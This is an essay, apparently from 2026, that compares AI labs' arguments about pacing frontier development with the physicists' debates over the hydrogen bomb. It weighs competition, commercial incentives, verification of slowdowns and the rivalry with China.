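In November, Amodei (2026) recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that once he understood the risks, he faced "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He dates this moral hesitation to the years before Anthropic existed. He decided that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that a careful company could therefore lower it for everyone. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

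This argument is convenient for a man who wants to run a leading AI company. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, puts more weight on money. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning. It was preparing to go public and telling people that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A slowdown for everyone would suit the leading company, and Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Karpf is willing to suppose that the concern is genuine, and a company can want a slowdown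 for safety and also profit from it.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had argued in June against stopping alone, because a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. It said a credible slowdown required several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. This may be correct, but it leaves out a smaller slowdown, in which a leading company could use some of its lead to be more cautious without being overtaken. Amodei says Anthropic has done this many times.

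### The charge of racing and Pachocki's safety bars

Coxon accuses Anthropic of racing towards self-improving AI. This is awkward for the company because Amodei warns of the same danger and says that AI has started to improve itself at Anthropic too.

Amodei's November essay can be read as a reply to the charge of racing. He denies that his strategy is to hurry to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind, and says the point is to show that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them. As evidence, he says that job candidates often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies take an interest in the practice once a few candidates tell them so. Competition does spread practices that help with hiring, but slowing down could make a company less attractive to ambitious researchers.

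Pachocki wants limits that bind every company. He proposes turning the companies' own safety commitments into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

Until governments adopt such bars, each company decides for itself whether to hold back, and it may later reverse that decision. In 1945 Arthur Compton would have preferred defeat to a victory won with the hydrogen bomb, but within about three years he wanted the United States to have it first.

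Apart from fascination and money, the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities is another obstacle to an agreement to slow down. Pachocki writes that it is becoming harder to understand exactly how capable a model is. Rivalry could make agreement even harder, since any measure will suit some companies' methods better than others'. The physicists of 1949 had an easier problem. Fermi and Rabi thought that existing methods could probably detect a hydrogen bomb test by anyone who broke a pledge, whereas a training run leaves no airborne debris to detect.

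### Breakthroughs in mathematics

AI's results in mathematics can attract and alarm the same people. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI said that within four years AI had come to do superhuman software engineering, speed up scientific research and make "frontier math breakthroughs". He added that progress showed no signs of slowing down.

A mathematician may well find such breakthroughs wonderful and also worry about recursive self-improvement, because an AI that can do original mathematics may soon do original AI research too. Hans Bethe had a similar reaction to the Teller–Ulam design. He called it a stroke of genius, but it also frightened him because the Soviets could think of it too.

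Bethe and his colleagues did the calculations themselves. Feynman and Taylor described the pleasure of being absorbed in a problem, and AI researchers may feel less of it if AI does most of the solving. Fortune reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers who need help because agents now do much of that work, though people still choose the priorities. If this continues, fascination could become a weaker reason for researchers to keep going, or it could turn into the wish to see what the next model can do. Either way, the company would still have customers, investors and competitors as reasons to continue.

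### Germany and the rival companies

The Manhattan Project began with one enemy, Germany, which could be defeated. Rotblat had joined because he worried that Germany might build a bomb, and he lost that reason when Chadwick told him that Germany was not working on one. No single piece of news could end the worry about competitors for someone at Anthropic. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies would remain.

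Fear of China also differs from physicists' fear of Germany in 1941, when they thought Germany might well be ahead. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and says they already have a substantial lead in computing power. That argument is closer to James Byrnes's wish in May 1945 to keep the United States ahead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, in part because Chinese companies benefit from capable American models. Both pieces are by people who favour safety rules, and neither shows that the American lead would survive a long pause largely intact.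 But if both are even roughly right, fear of China is a poor reason to refuse any slowdown, though it remains a good reason not to stop altogether.

The same proposals look from the Chinese side like an attempt to stay ahead. The Huxiu article calls them an uneven brake, because a country that is behind and slows down will never catch up, and it describes audits and mandatory standards as a way to protect the front-runners' position by law. Soviet officials would probably have made a similar objection in 1949 if the United States had proposed a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, since the Americans would have kept their much larger stock of atomic bombs.

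### Trinity and continuous releases

Los Alamos worked towards the Trinity test, which was over in seconds, while AI companies release one model after another, each a little more capable than the last. AI development is more like Ted Taylor's list of improvements to fission bombs, because neither has a natural point at which to stop and think.

Oppenheimer said that people argue about what to do only after the technical success. Amodei gives a reason for waiting until then. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act as agents in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. In his view, today's models are worth studying, so extra time would now be useful. The argument does not depend on fascination, and it is probably right for technical research.

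It is less convincing for agreements between governments. Bethe hoped in 1950 that countries would find it easier to give up a weapon that did not yet exist. But by the time AI is capable enough to study properly, its developers have customers and shareholders, and governments know what it can do.

### Public argument and the freedom to leave

Rotblat had to keep his main reason for leaving Los Alamos to himself, while Coxon gave his reasons publicly. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal had Coxon's story 18 minutes before he posted it.

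The companies still keep secrets. Pachocki's forecast is based on "internal results", and Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies because outsiders cannot otherwise check the companies' work. Coxon wrote that executives "express fear privately" and choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. But a researcher with doubts in 2026 can easily find out that other people share them, which a physicist in 1944 could not do.

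Researchers who can speak openly about their doubts do not always resign, though. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and was still working at Anthropic. If secrecy had been the main reason doubtful physicists stayed at Los Alamos, we might expect more AI researchers to resign now that they can talk. The comparison is rough, because a researcher at Anthropic can also work on safety there, which nobody at Los Alamos could do in any useful sense. Leaving an AI company is also less final, because a person who quits can join a competitor, as Leike did, or a non-profit like Bengio's.

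### Government orders and private investment

President Truman's order of January 1950 settled for most of the scientists whether to build the hydrogen bomb, but no president has ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to build superintelligence. Their money comes from customers and from investors who expect a return. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports Coxon's complaint that the two companies are focused on beating each other.

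The heads of AI companies have more power to stop than Oppenheimer did. His committee could only recommend, and in 1945 he could not have cancelled Trinity on his own authority. Amodei and Altman can delay a model, though delay has drawbacks. A chief executive who says that competition leaves him no choice could still delay, but either does not want to accept those drawbacks or thinks it would be wrong to accept them.

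The contrast is only partial, because the American government has started to give AI companies orders too. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The Council also mentions a report that half a dozen of the company's engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. If that kind of work grows, AI researchers could end up more like the scientists at the weapons laboratories, with an enemy named by their government and less freedom to discuss their work.

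### Where the comparison misleads

On the evidence of 2026, quoting Oppenheimer to explain why clever people build AI they fear draws attention to the wrong thing. Coxon, the employees, Pachocki and Amodei all describe a problem between organisations, in which each company thinks it would gain little by stopping alone. Researchers who took no pleasure in their work would face the same problem. More soul-searching would not solve it, but agreements and ways of checking them might.

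"Technically sweet" also describes a design, but Pachocki says AI is "grown more than designed". He attributes progress mostly to repeating a simple step on enormous amounts of computing power, and treats new algorithms as discoveries along the way. The hydrogen bomb became possible in 1951 because two people had an idea. AI may never have a comparable idea that convinces everyone.

Delaying AI may delay benefits such as a cure for cancer, whereas a country that went without a hydrogen bomb gave up only a means of deterring an enemy or destroying a city. The comparison with weapons therefore makes continuing with AI look like a moral failure from the start, when it may reflect a judgement that the benefits outweigh a risk nobody can measure. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate. The Huxiu article goes further and traces the fear of AI to Western stories about creations that turn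 on their makers. That does not refute the fear, since a familiar story can come true, but it is a fair warning against treating AI as if it were already known to be as dangerous as a bomb.

### Where it informs

The hydrogen bomb is a much better comparison for AI companies than the Manhattan Project. Its critics in 1949 were insiders too, and they disagreed about whether to promise restraint unconditionally or only if the rival did the same. Fermi and Rabi held the second view, and Anthropic's position in June was a version of it. Bethe later thought that if such bombs were possible, the United States should have them first, and Coxon heard a similar view at Anthropic.

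The history also gives a reason to be cautious about people's accounts of their own motives. Amodei and Pachocki run research at companies that need investors, staff and the goodwill of governments, so they are unlikely to publish an essay saying they could not resist the problem. Teller admitted to that attraction in a private letter, and Hinton did so at the end of a conference. Rivalry may be what really keeps the AI companies from slowing down, but it is also the most presentable reason to give, much as fear of Hitler was for the physicists.

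Work at Los Alamos continued after the stated reason for it, the threat of a German bomb, had disappeared. So anyone who says that only competition keeps them going should be able to say what they would do without it. An agreement that companies and countries could verify would test their answer. The physicists never had such a test, because Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb without first trying the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. The United States and China have so far got no further than a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.
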